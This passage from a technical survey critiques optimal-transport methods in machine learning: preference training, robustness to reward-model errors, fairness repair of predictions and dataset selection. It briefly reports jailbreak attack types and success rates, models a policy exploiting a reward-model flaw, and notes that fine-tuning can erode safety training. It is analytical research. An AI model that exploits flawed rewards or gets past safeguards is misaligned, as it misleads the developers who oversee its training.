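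It is less clear that the improvement comes from measuring meaning accurately. More Sinkhorn rounds should bring the plan closer to the optimum, but increasing them from 10 to 30 lowered the win rate on summaries from 61% to 54%. The WPR and KL penalties were also strongly correlated (0.92), and the WPR penalty was usually smaller once Na and colleagues put both on a common scale. A useful control would assign the embeddings to the wrong tokens and retune $\beta$, keeping everything else the same. If the win rate stayed above 50%, the distances between tokens would not explain the improvement.

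WPR also has no defence against a wrong reward except to limit how far the model moves from the reference model, and it penalises some changes only lightly. If the embeddings of "5" and "50" lie close together, the model can swap one for the other with little penalty, even where a flawed reward model might favour the wrong dose. Na and colleagues measure the quality of answers but don't track a proxy and a gold score during training, so their experiments don't test whether WPR delays over-optimisation.

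#### PLOT

While WPR pulls a model towards its starting point, PLOT pulls it towards a distribution of preferred tokens. Zhu, Bai and colleagues add a term to the loss of an existing method such as DPO:

$$\text{loss} = \text{original loss} + \alpha\, W_1(Q, P).$$

Here $Q$ is the model's distribution over tokens, $P$ is the target, and $\alpha$ is 8 in the experiments. To save time, they reduce each token's embedding $e_i$ to its length, so the cost is

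$$c_{ij} = \big|\, \|e_i\| - \|e_j\| \,\big|.$$

This puts all tokens on a line, where $W_1$ is easy to compute. Zhu, Bai and colleagues describe this cost as rich in semantic information, but it ignores the direction of the embeddings, so two embeddings of equal length that point in opposite directions have zero cost between them.

The target has a more serious problem. To build it, Zhu, Bai and colleagues take each token's share of the preferred answers minus its share of the rejected answers. They then subtract the lowest of these differences from all of them, so that none is negative, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Let $d_i$ be the difference for token $i$ and let $-m$ be the lowest difference. Since the differences add up to zero, the target for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens is

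$$P_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{d_i}{m}\right).$$

Suppose $n$ is 100,000 and $m$ is 0.01. A token that never appears in the data gets a probability of 1/100,000, and one whose share is one percentage point higher in the preferred answers gets only 2/100,000. Changing at most 0.1% of the probability mass would make the target completely uniform. Taken literally, the new term therefore carries very little information about preferences. It mostly penalizes confident next-token predictions, and its target is the same for every prompt.

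PLOT nevertheless lowered the success rate of attacks in all 72 combinations of three models, four training methods and six attacks. The table compares versions of PLOT on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first attack, another language model writes harmful requests. In the second, the attacking model uses earlier attempts as examples. In the third, an algorithm searches for text that breaks the Llama model's safeguards.

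| Training | Written requests | Requests from examples | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 25.8% | 30.1% |
| DPO with DEFT, which rewards preferred tokens directly | 5.7% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| DPO with PLOT, equal costs between tokens | 4.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| DPO with PLOT, costs from embeddings | 4.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |

The version with equal costs achieved between 87% and 90% of the improvement on these attacks. It uses total variation, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on distances between tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence also helped, though less. In a smaller test of written requests, it lowered the success rate from 8.6% to 5.8%, while PLOT lowered it to 4.3%.

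Zhu, Bai and colleagues also tried KL, which gave infinite values. They attribute this to the size of the vocabulary, but their construction always gives at least one token a target probability of exactly zero, which is enough to make KL infinite in one direction. Adding a tiny constant to the target would fix this. A fairer test would include both that version of KL and PLOT with an exactly uniform target. If the uniform target worked equally well, the preference data in $P$ would be unnecessary.

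The attacks did not appear in the training data, so PLOT probably offers some protection beyond the examples it trains on. Adding PLOT to DPO didn't noticeably hurt general ability. The AlpacaEval win rate was 17.9% before training, 13.6% after DPO and 14.1% after DPO with PLOT. These tests don't show what happens when the preferences themselves are wrong, where mistaken labels would affect both the original loss and the target.

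### Minimising regret

Wang and colleagues address errors in the reward model directly. They ask how much a language model could lose if the true rewards differed from the learned ones. Regret is the gap between the reward that a model earns and the reward it could have earned by always giving the best answer. For a prompt with possible answers $1, \dots, n$, answer probabilities $\pi_i$ and true rewards $s_i$,

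$$\text{regret} = \max_i s_i - \sum_i \pi_i s_i.$$

Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) chooses the probabilities that minimise the worst regret over a set of plausible rewards. The set contains all rewards $s_i$ whose $\ell_1$ distance from the learned rewards $\hat r_i$, $\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i|$, is at most the error budget $\delta$. Standard DRO uses the same set but maximises the worst average reward.

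Suppose a prompt has two answers with learned rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the budget is 1. If the model always gives the first answer, the worst case adds the whole budget to the second. The rewards are then 1 and 1.5, and the regret is 0.5. If the model instead gives the first answer 75% of the time, its average reward in that case is 1.125, so the regret is 0.375. If the whole budget is added to the first answer, the rewards are 2 and 0.5, the model's average reward is 1.625, and the regret is again 0.375.

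| Probabilities | Learned reward | Worst average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

DRRO picks the second row and standard DRO picks the third. DRRO always gives the first answer when the budget is 0.5 or less, and gives it 52.5% of the time when the budget is 10. As the budget grows, DRRO spreads probability over more answers, starting with those closest to the top, until all answers are almost equally likely.

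#### From regret to a bonus

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a bonus added to the reward during training. The exact method adds $\delta$ to the reward of the answer with the highest value of $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. This favours high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives. In the example, if the model gives the first answer more than 75% of the time, the second gets the bonus, and its reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Below 75%, the first gets the bonus, so training settles at 75%.

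The best version in the experiments spreads the bonus over several answers:

$$\text{new reward} = \hat r_i + \delta\, \frac{e^{(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j - \delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the bonus on fewer answers. The method estimates the bonus from 16 sampled answers per prompt and increases the budget as the model moves away from its starting point. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others in its group.

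Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities within each group to add up to 1. As written, their sampled formula can make the bonus nearly vanish. With two equally likely answers that both score 1, a scaled budget of 5 and $\tau = 2$, each answer gets a bonus of 2.5. If one answer is 10,000 times as likely as the other, neither gets a bonus of more than about 0.001. Two 100-token answers can easily differ that much in probability. The code may handle the probabilities differently, but the paper doesn't describe another method.

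With this budget, the algorithm also behaves very differently from the exact solution in its theory. The fixed setting corresponds to an average error of 2.5 for every possible answer. If no text scores more than 2.5 below the average, the exact solution would make an answer that scores 2.5 above average only twice as likely as an average one. Since most possible texts are gibberish, the model would mostly produce gibberish. The algorithm avoids this by considering only answers that the model already gives, so the exact worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to it.

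#### Where is the transport?

Different users may have different rewards, so Wang and colleagues start with a Wasserstein ball of probability distributions over reward functions, centred on the learned reward function. They prove that this ball reduces to the simple limit on total error above, because a model's average reward depends only on the mean reward of each answer. If a distribution is within $\delta$ of the learned rewards, so is its mean. Any mean within $\delta$ is also possible, because all users could share exactly those rewards.

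So the algorithm never computes a transport plan, and someone could derive the same method without mentioning transport. The transport cost also measures distance between lists of rewards, not between answers. If the reward model overrates one flattering answer, it probably overrates its paraphrases too, but the set treats their errors as unrelated apart from the shared budget. Wasserstein direct preference optimisation does use distances between texts, though with the problems described earlier.

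#### What the gold scores show

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO, spread-out bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
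| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 |
| Five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Five reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

The best version of DRRO improved on GRPO by 0.16, but the version that follows the exact solution most closely did worse than both GRPO and PPO. Minimising regret was therefore not enough to improve on GRPO. The improvement also depended on how Wang and colleagues spread the bonus and set the budget, and they tried 20 combinations of settings for the best version. Standard DRO used a fixed budget, so the gap of 0.64 between DRO and DRRO doesn't come only from the choice between reward and regret.

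The gold reward is itself a model's score, so if both reward models favour confident-sounding answers, it can keep rising while people find the answers worse. Human judgements of the final answers would be better evidence. The gold model never updated the language model directly, but it labelled the 20,000 comparisons that trained the proxy, and Wang and colleagues also used it to set the initial budget and tune the method. A developer with a gold model this good would probably train on it instead of the proxy. Stopping training at the peak also requires the gold score.

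The benefit also depends on the proxy's quality. When Wang and colleagues used a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of comparisons, the methods performed much more alike.

#### When the reward model overrates a bad answer

Wang and colleagues prove that exact DRRO earns at least as much true reward as standard DRO if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top-ranked answer earns the most true reward, so no robust method is needed. Over-optimisation is a problem because the reward model misranks some of the answers that training makes common.

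Suppose an honest answer's learned and true rewards are both 1, while an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. With a budget of 1, DRRO always gives the exploit, because the error of 10 in its learned reward is far outside the assumed set. Raising the budget to 10 puts the true rewards inside the set, but DRRO still gives the exploit 70% of the time, for an average true reward of −3.2. Standard DRO gives each answer half the time, for an average of −2.

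DRRO does worse here because regret counts missing an excellent answer as heavily as giving a terrible one. That may be reasonable for summaries, where a bad answer wastes a little time. For medical advice or an agent that can delete files, a developer may care more about the worst outcome than about missed opportunities. Standard DRO's caution then helps, even though it lowers the average score.

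## Can transport repair unfair predictions?

A model that performs well on average can still give one group of people systematically lower scores than another. This matters most when lenders, employers or schools use the scores to make decisions. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Optimal transport can achieve this with the smallest possible change to the predictions, but even that change may be unfair to the people it affects.

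Deleting the group label from the data doesn't achieve parity, because a model can still infer much about the label from other features. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of height, which is strongly correlated with sex.

Developers can apply transport to a model's input data or to its predictions. In 2019, Paula Gordaliza and colleagues proposed moving each group's input data to a common Wasserstein barycentre before training. In 2020, Evgenii Chzhen and colleagues showed how to move each group's predictions to a barycentre without changing the model, as did Thibaut Le Gouic and colleagues in separate work.

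### Moving the predictions

Suppose a model predicts grades of 2, 4 and 6 for the three people in group A, and 4, 6 and 8 for the three in group B. The barycentre averages the two groups rank by rank, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Everyone in A gains one point and everyone in B loses one, so the mean squared change is 1. Other ways of reaching parity give a larger mean squared change.

| Method | New predictions in both groups | Mean squared change |
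|---|---|---|
| Move both groups to the barycentre | 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| Lower B to match A | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
| Give everyone the same grade | 5, 5, 5 | 3.67 |

Chzhen's and Le Gouic's teams proved that the barycentre is the best choice under squared error. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate possible predictor, which gives the average outcome for people with the same features in the same group. The squared error of any other predictor is the error of $f^*$ plus the mean squared difference between the two predictors. Parity requires the new predictions to have one distribution $\nu$ in every group. Moving group $s$ from its original distribution $\nu_s$ to $\nu$ costs at least $W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu)$, so the smallest possible loss of accuracy is

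$$\min_\nu \sum_s w_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu),$$

where $w_s$ is the group's share of the population. This is the price of fairness, and the barycentre is the $\nu$ that achieves it. In the example the price is 1, so if $f^*$ had a mean squared error of 3, the best predictor with parity has an error of 4.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) states the theorem under the main condition that the predictions of $f^*$ have a density in each group. With a density, people who share a prediction don't have to be given different repaired predictions. The predictions in the example have no density, but the repair still works because each group has three points of equal weight. The predictor must also be able to use the group label.

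For real models, which differ from $f^*$, the theorem guarantees only that the change to the predictions is the smallest possible. That change can improve accuracy. If the correct predictions for both groups were 4, 6 and 8, the original model would be wrong by 2 for everyone in A. Moving both groups to 3, 5 and 7 would cut the average squared error from 2 to 1.

The theorem's solution minimises the average loss, so predictions can change most for people in small groups. If A made up 90% of the population, the barycentre would be 2.2, 4.2 and 6.2. People in A would gain 0.2 points and people in B would lose 1.8. Weighting the groups equally would change everyone's prediction by 1 point, but the mean squared change would rise from 0.36 to 1.

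### Partial repair

A developer who finds the full price too high can move the predictions part of the way. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, use a formula from earlier work by Chzhen and Nicolas Schreuder. To keep a share $\alpha$ of the original unfairness, the new prediction is

$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\, f^* + (1 - \sqrt{\alpha})\, f_0,$$

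where $f_0$ is the fully repaired prediction. The loss of accuracy is $(1 - \sqrt{\alpha})^2$ times the full price. With $\alpha = 1/4$, everyone moves halfway to the barycentre. This removes 75% of the unfairness for 25% of the price.

This favorable result depends on measuring unfairness by squared distance. In the example, the halfway predictions are 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 for A, and 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 for B. The gap between the group averages falls by only half, from 2 to 1. If a school admits everyone with a predicted grade above 5, it still admits one person from A and two from B, as it did before the repair. A developer should therefore check partial repair against the actual decision rule.

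### Moving the input data

Total repair, a method from Gordaliza and colleagues, moves each group's features to the barycentre and trains the model on the result. If the groups' repaired features have the same distribution, every model that uses only those features satisfies parity. One repair can therefore serve many models, including ones the developer can't modify. Gordaliza and colleagues also proved that, for the best possible classifiers, the extra error from repair is at most a constant times a weighted measure of the Wasserstein distance between the groups.

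The repair has to move the features jointly. Suppose half of group A has features (0, 0) and half has (1, 1), while half of B has (0, 1) and half has (1, 0). Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both groups, but a model can separate the groups perfectly by checking whether the two features are equal. Joint repair solves this problem but needs a transport map in many dimensions.

Total repair also needs a rule for people outside the sample. *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the map to new applicants without solving the transport problem again. Each repaired training point $\tilde{x}_i$ gets an offset $\psi_i$, and a new applicant with features $x$ moves to the point with the highest value of $\langle x, \tilde{x}_i \rangle - \psi_i$. The offsets ensure that everyone in the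 training data keeps their own repaired point. An optional second step smooths the map so similar applicants in the same group get similar repairs. The method assumes that new applicants come from the same distributions as the training data.

De-Diego and colleagues tested this on German credit records for 1,000 people, with applicants aged 25 or under as the disadvantaged group. They measured disparate impact, the share of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the share in the favoured group, where 1 means parity. Disparate impact improved for at least one of three classifiers, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is weak evidence for the method because they repaired only one feature, the credit amount. For a single feature, matching percentiles and interpolating between them would give much the same result.

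*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) compares many ways of computing the barycentre, and three of them show the range. A discrete solver works with all the data at once. A gradient-flow method, introduced in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, 2025), starts from random points and moves them towards the barycentre using small batches of data. BaryFM, which the 2026 paper introduces, trains a neural network to move each person's data along a continuous path to the barycentre. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the repaired data, followed by its disparate impact.

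| Data | No repair | Discrete solver | Gradient flow | BaryFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, by sex | 80.8%, 0.51 | 78.8%, 1.02 | 78.7%, 1.03 | 79.7%, 1.01 |
| COMPAS: reoffending, by race | 69.2%, 0.66 | 67.0%, 1.01 | 65.9%, 0.98 | 67.6%, 1.02 |
| Credit: default, by sex | 80.8%, 0.97 | 80.0%, 1.00 | 77.0%, 0.99 | 80.8%, 0.99 |
| NLSY: income, by sex and race | 83.7%, 0.84 | 81.3%, 0.96 | 81.0%, 1.00 | 82.4%, 1.00 |

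All three brought disparate impact close to 1, and BaryFM lost the least accuracy. But BaryFM's result on the Adult data has a reported spread of 0.17, so a single run could easily miss parity. Montesuma also chose to report the version of BaryFM with the best balance between fairness and accuracy, which favours BaryFM in the comparison. The NLSY data have four groups, and the score averages three ratios, so it could be 1.00 even if one group were well above parity and another well below it.

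A poor solver can increase unfairness. One neural method worsened disparate impact, lowering it from 0.51 to 0.36 on the Adult data and from 0.84 to 0.75 on NLSY. Developers therefore have to measure parity after the repair rather than assume it. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of training on the original data and moving only the predictions. These datasets have between 5 and 22 features, so the results are weak evidence about repairing embeddings with thousands of dimensions.

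BaryFM also allows partial repair, because the developer can stop moving people before they reach the barycentre. As people moved further towards it, disparate impact usually came closer to 1 and accuracy fell.

### Small groups and intersections

Moving predictions is a one-dimensional problem, so it needs far less data than moving features. Fukuchi proves that training an ordinary model and then moving its predictions can achieve the best possible rate of learning under parity. The proof needs several conditions, including a limit on how much the transport maps stretch or squeeze the predictions. The error has one part from ordinary prediction and another from estimating the maps. The second part depends on

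$$\tilde{n} = \min_s \frac{n_s}{w_s},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of examples from group $s$. Suppose a group has a weight of 10% but supplies only 100 of 10,000 examples. Then $\tilde{n}$ is 1,000, so the bound is as loose as if the developer had only 1,000 examples in the right proportions. The theorem also guarantees parity only in the limit, as the sample from every group grows.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues provide software that repairs predictions for one attribute after another, such as sex and then race. It needs only the predictions and group labels, not the true outcomes. It measures unfairness by adding up the unfairness for each attribute, so it can miss differences between groups defined by more than one attribute. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to all white men and black women, and 0 to all white women and black men. If the four groups are equally large, men and women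 have the same distribution of scores, as do black and white people, so the measured unfairness is zero.

A developer can avoid this by treating every combination of attributes as its own group, but the groups shrink quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with three values each give 243 combinations, so 10,000 people would average 41 per group. In a group of that size, the estimated percentile of a score can easily be off by 8 points, and many groups will be smaller.

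### Does equal rank mean equal merit?

The repair preserves the order within each group and gives the same score to people with the same rank in different groups. In the first example, one person in A and one in B both had a predicted grade of 6. After the repair, the person from A has a 7 and the person from B has a 5.

Whether this is fair depends on why the groups differ. If school records understate the ability of everyone in A by two points, the two people with a 6 are not equally able, and the repair puts everyone in the right order. If instead the records are accurate but only the strongest members of B applied, the repair gives equally able people different scores because of who else in their group applied. The predictions can look identical in both cases, so collecting more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

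Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose 30% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. A lender wants to approve the same share $t$ of people who would repay in both groups, and the same share $u$ of people who would default. Parity then requires

$$0.3t + 0.7u = 0.6t + 0.4u,$$

which is true only if $t = u$. The lender would have to approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes the predictions useless. So a lender with useful predictions has to give up either parity or equal error rates, at least in part.

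The transport map can support the repair as a counterfactual only if changing groups would preserve everyone's rank, and if nothing else, such as who chose to apply, explains the gap. Suppose the map sends A's predictions of 2, 4 and 6 to B's 4, 6 and 8. If ranks are preserved, the person with a 2 would have had a 4 as a member of B. But changing groups could also reverse the order, so that 2 becomes 8, 4 becomes 6 and 6 becomes 4. Both possibilities produce the same two distributions. With several features, the equivalent of preserving rank is that the causal change must be the gradient of a convex function, which is even harder to check.

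### Parity among people of equal ability

Generali Lince and colleagues respond to these problems by requiring parity only among people with the same underlying ability. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate a person's ability from their record and group.
2. Find the rank of their prediction among people in the same group with similar ability.
3. Replace the prediction with the average of all the groups' predictions at that rank and ability level.

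They prove that exact parity at every ability level is equivalent to a form of counterfactual fairness. If a person's group changed but their ability did not, the distribution of their prediction would stay the same. Chance events, such as a distraction during homework, are redrawn in the counterfactual, so the equivalence does not establish the exact score the person would have had. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group membership and can be determined exactly from the person's record and group.

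A predictor can satisfy ordinary parity perfectly while treating equally able people differently. In an extreme simulation, higher ability raised the recorded score in one group and lowered it in the other, so ordinary parity matched the most able people in the first group with the least able in the second.

They also predicted the first-year grades of Black and white students in a dataset of more than 21,000 students at US law schools. They estimated ability in two ways, with a causal model and with a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE). In the table, the original model scores 1 in every column, and lower values are better. Both gaps are squared Wasserstein distances.

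| Ability estimate | Method | Prediction error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Ordinary barycentre | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Barycentre at each ability level | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| VAE | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| VAE | Ordinary barycentre | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
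| VAE | Barycentre at each ability level | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model's estimate, the new method removed almost all of both gaps and reduced accuracy about as much as the ordinary barycentre did. With the VAE's estimate, it left 77% of the overall gap between Black and white students, probably because the estimate differed between the two groups. The ordinary barycentre nearly eliminated the overall gap in both cases, but it made the gap at equal ability almost 17 times as large when measured with the VAE's estimate.

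The choice of ability estimate therefore seems to matter more than the transport method. But the two halves of the table aren't perfectly comparable. The ordinary barycentre doesn't use ability, yet its error differs between the halves, so something else in the setup must have changed too. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist if the ability estimate is poor or still depends on the group.

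Dividing people by ability also makes the groups smaller. With 1,000 people in two groups and a smoothness constant of 1, the rule from Generali Lince and colleagues splits ability into seven intervals. A group with 10% of the population then has about 14 people in each interval. The method uses half of them to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate the predictions at each rank. They also prove that no method can in general learn the best fair predictor faster than $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. For predictions between −1 and 1, their guarantee on the remaining unfairness becomes informative only at about 2.6 million people.

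### Using the group label

All of these repairs use a person's group to choose the map. Without the group, a repair can require larger changes to the predictions. In the first example, a person with a prediction of 4 should move up to 5 in A but down to 3 in B. If the developer can see only the predictions, everyone with a 4 must get the same new score. The two groups can then have the same distribution only if the people with predictions of 2 and 8 also get the same score. The repair with the smallest mean squared change gives both of them a 5 and leaves everyone else unchanged. Its mean squared change is 3, three times as large as when the group is known, and the person with the highest prediction now scores below people who had a 6. A model with more features can do better, but partly by using them to guess the group.

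The law often restricts use of the group label. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, bars employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Moving each group's scores to a barycentre appears to do that. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and its regulations generally restrict asking applicants about them, so a lender may not have the label the repair needs. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even when statistics showed different risks.

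There are also legal arguments for using group data. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a test that looks neutral can be illegal if it excludes far more Black applicants and doesn't measure their ability to do the job. An employer can hardly check for this without knowing applicants' groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Developers therefore have a stronger legal case for using group labels to choose features and check a model than for changing individual scores afterwards.

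The EU's AI Act (2024) makes a similar distinction. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission doesn't settle whether a finished system may give two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of their ethnicity.

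## Can transport tell how alike two datasets are?

Fairness repairs bring two groups' data closer together. Developers also compare whole datasets without changing them, for example to find useful training data, check whether it contains leaked test questions, or see how closely a model's survey answers match people's.

### Comparing inputs and labels together

Two labelled datasets may have no classes in common. One might sort prompts into "harmful" and "benign", and another into "medical", "legal" and "other". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solve this problem by treating each class as a distribution of inputs. Let $\alpha_y$ be the distribution of the inputs with label $y$. The cost of moving an example $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$ is

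$$c = \Big( d(x, x')^p + W_p^p(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'}) \Big)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ is usually 1 or 2. The optimal transport dataset distance is the lowest total cost of moving one dataset onto the other under this cost function.

Suppose four prompts lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. One dataset puts 0 and 1 in one class and 10 and 11 in the other. A second dataset has the same prompts but groups 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. The distance between the inputs alone is zero. With $p = 1$, the distance from a class in one dataset to a class in the other is either 4.5 or 5.5, and the dataset distance is 5.

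Class names don't affect the dataset distance. That makes sense for transfer learning, where a developer trains a model on one dataset and adapts it to another with new classes, but it can be disastrous for safety labels. If a second dataset copies the first but swaps "harmful" and "benign", the distance between them is zero, because each class in one dataset has the same examples as a class in the other. Yet a perfect classifier for the first dataset would mislabel every example in the second.

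Computing all the distances between classes is slow. With large classes, the worst-case time grows as $n^5 \log n$ for $n$ examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore fit a Gaussian to each class and use the general form of the Gaussian cost from the first section:

$$W_2^2 = \|m_\alpha - m_\beta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_\alpha + \Sigma_\beta - 2\big(\Sigma_\alpha^{1/2}\Sigma_\beta\Sigma_\alpha^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

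Here $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In $d$ dimensions, this step takes time that grows as $n^2 d + d^3$. The shortcut never gives a larger dataset distance than the exact method, but it can miss differences. Under it, two classes with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, even if one is a single cluster and the other is two.

In the original experiments, a smaller distance predicted more successful transfer. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi trained a small image classifier on one dataset, fine-tuned its top layers on another, and compared its error with that of a model trained only on the second. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was closer to a set of handwritten letters than to USPS, another set of digits, and the letters were also the best source for MNIST. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found a similar correlation for seven text datasets. But training on another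 dataset first often made the language model BERT much worse, so using even the closest dataset may be worse than using none.

They reject the distance between class averages as too simple for real data, but their experiments don't test whether it predicts transfer less well. They also deliberately leave the model out of their own distance, so it can't show that a dataset suits one model better than another.

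### What is one more example worth?

Duality can tell a developer which examples to add to a dataset. For a general cost function, the dual problem gives each source point a price $f_i$ and each target point a price $g_j$, and maximises

$$\sum_i a_i f_i + \sum_j b_j g_j \quad \text{subject to } f_i + g_j \le c(x_i, y_j).$$

The maximum of the dual problem equals the lowest transport cost. So if the optimal dual potentials $f_i$ are unique up to a constant, shifting a little mass from source point $k$ to source point $i$ changes the cost by $f_i - f_k$ per unit of mass. Solving the transport problem once therefore gives a value for every example.

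*Get More for Less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) uses these prices in a method called GOT-D. In the paper's example, a model's original training data contain 99% cats and 1% dogs, but its new task has equal numbers of each. If moving mass between cats and dogs costs 1 per unit, the transport cost is 0.49. The price of a cat is 1 higher than the price of a dog, so shifting 1% of the mass from cats to dogs lowers the cost by 0.01. GOT-D therefore selects only dogs, whereas matching the new task exactly would make half of the selected examples cats, which the model already knows well.

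Kang and colleagues argue that a lightly fine-tuned model reflects a mixture of its old and new training data. Moving this mixture closer to the target lowers the earlier Lipschitz bound on the model's loss. But the prices are valid only for small changes. In the example, once the selected data make up more than 49.5% of the mixture, dogs become too common. The prices can also lead GOT-D to fill one gap before another. If birds are as rare as dogs but twice as far from cats, GOT-D selects every available bird before the first dog.

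In the experiment most relevant to alignment, Kang and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. They used GOT-D to select 20,000 web texts, moving either toward a set of 2,500 clean texts or away from a set of 2,500 toxic ones. After fine-tuning, they generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. The last column gives average accuracy on eight other tasks.

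| Selected texts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 67% | 25% | 42.2% |
| Random | 58% | 20% | 42.9% |
| DSIR, which matches word frequencies | 63% | 23% | 42.1% |
| Lowest toxicity scores | 44% | 13% | 41.3% |
| GOT-D, away from toxic texts | 39% | 10% | 42.6% |
| GOT-D, towards clean texts | 28% | 7% | 40.8% |

GOT-D did better than selecting the texts with the lowest toxicity scores, even though the same software produced those scores and evaluated the results. It also did best according to a second toxicity detector. The comparison lacks a baseline that selects the texts nearest to the 2,500 clean ones, so we can't tell how much the transport plan contributed. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, which is long enough to detect insults but not most dangerous advice.

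GOT-D raised BERT's average score on eight text-classification tasks from 82.7 to 83.8, while the next-best method reached 83.1. Differences this small could be partly noise.

#### From transport to nearest neighbours

Ordinary transport requires every candidate example to send out its full mass, which is strange when the aim is to leave most candidates out. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) drops this requirement. Each of $M$ target examples must send out a mass of $1/M$, but a candidate can receive any amount, including none. With that change alone, the optimal plan sends each target example's mass to its nearest candidate. *TSDS* adds a term that favours spreading the mass, so each target example divides it among its $K$ nearest candidates instead.

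The transport problem is now a nearest-neighbour search. TSDS also gives near-duplicates less weight, so three copies of a text count about as much as one.

Liu and colleagues compared TSDS with LESS, which selects the candidates whose training gradients are most similar to those of the target examples. TSDS used the same kind of gradients, so the comparison mainly tests the selection rule. Each method selected 1% of 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama and Mistral models. TSDS did better by 1.4 to 4.6 points on reasoning tasks and on questions in many languages, but slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

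*TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) changes the cost function by rescaling the gradients so that no direction dominates the distance, much as a Mahalanobis cost does. It then selects the candidate nearest to each target example, then the second nearest, and so on. In one version, it stops when the transport distance to held-out target examples starts to rise. The table shows the scores of fine-tuned models on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

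| Training data | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Random 5% | 60.8 | 63.5 |
| LESS, 5% | 62.6 | 66.3 |
| TAROT, 5% | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| TAROT with the stopping rule | 63.6 (0.21% of the data) | 68.9 (0.13%) |

The stopping rule uses transport to decide when to stop adding data, which nearest neighbours alone can't do. On MMLU, however, TAROT and LESS were within 0.3 points of each other when each selected 5% of the data.

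The cost function seems to matter a lot. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues measured how well their distance predicted the effect of changing the training data. The distance's score fell from 0.098 to 0.017 without the rescaling.

All three methods need examples of what the developer wants. Liu and colleagues used only nine for the multilingual task, and they warn that selection can exaggerate biases in such a set. Feng and colleagues warn that TAROT can overfit to a small target set. A developer who supplies a few polite refusals as the target may get a model that refuses too much.

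### Do distances predict a loss of safety?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data look harmless. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses transport to choose safer data. It gives each fine-tuning example a weight, and the weights form a distribution $P_w$. It then chooses the weights that minimise

$$(1 - \lambda)\, \mathrm{OT}(P_w, \text{safe examples}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{OT}(P_w, \text{harmful examples}),$$

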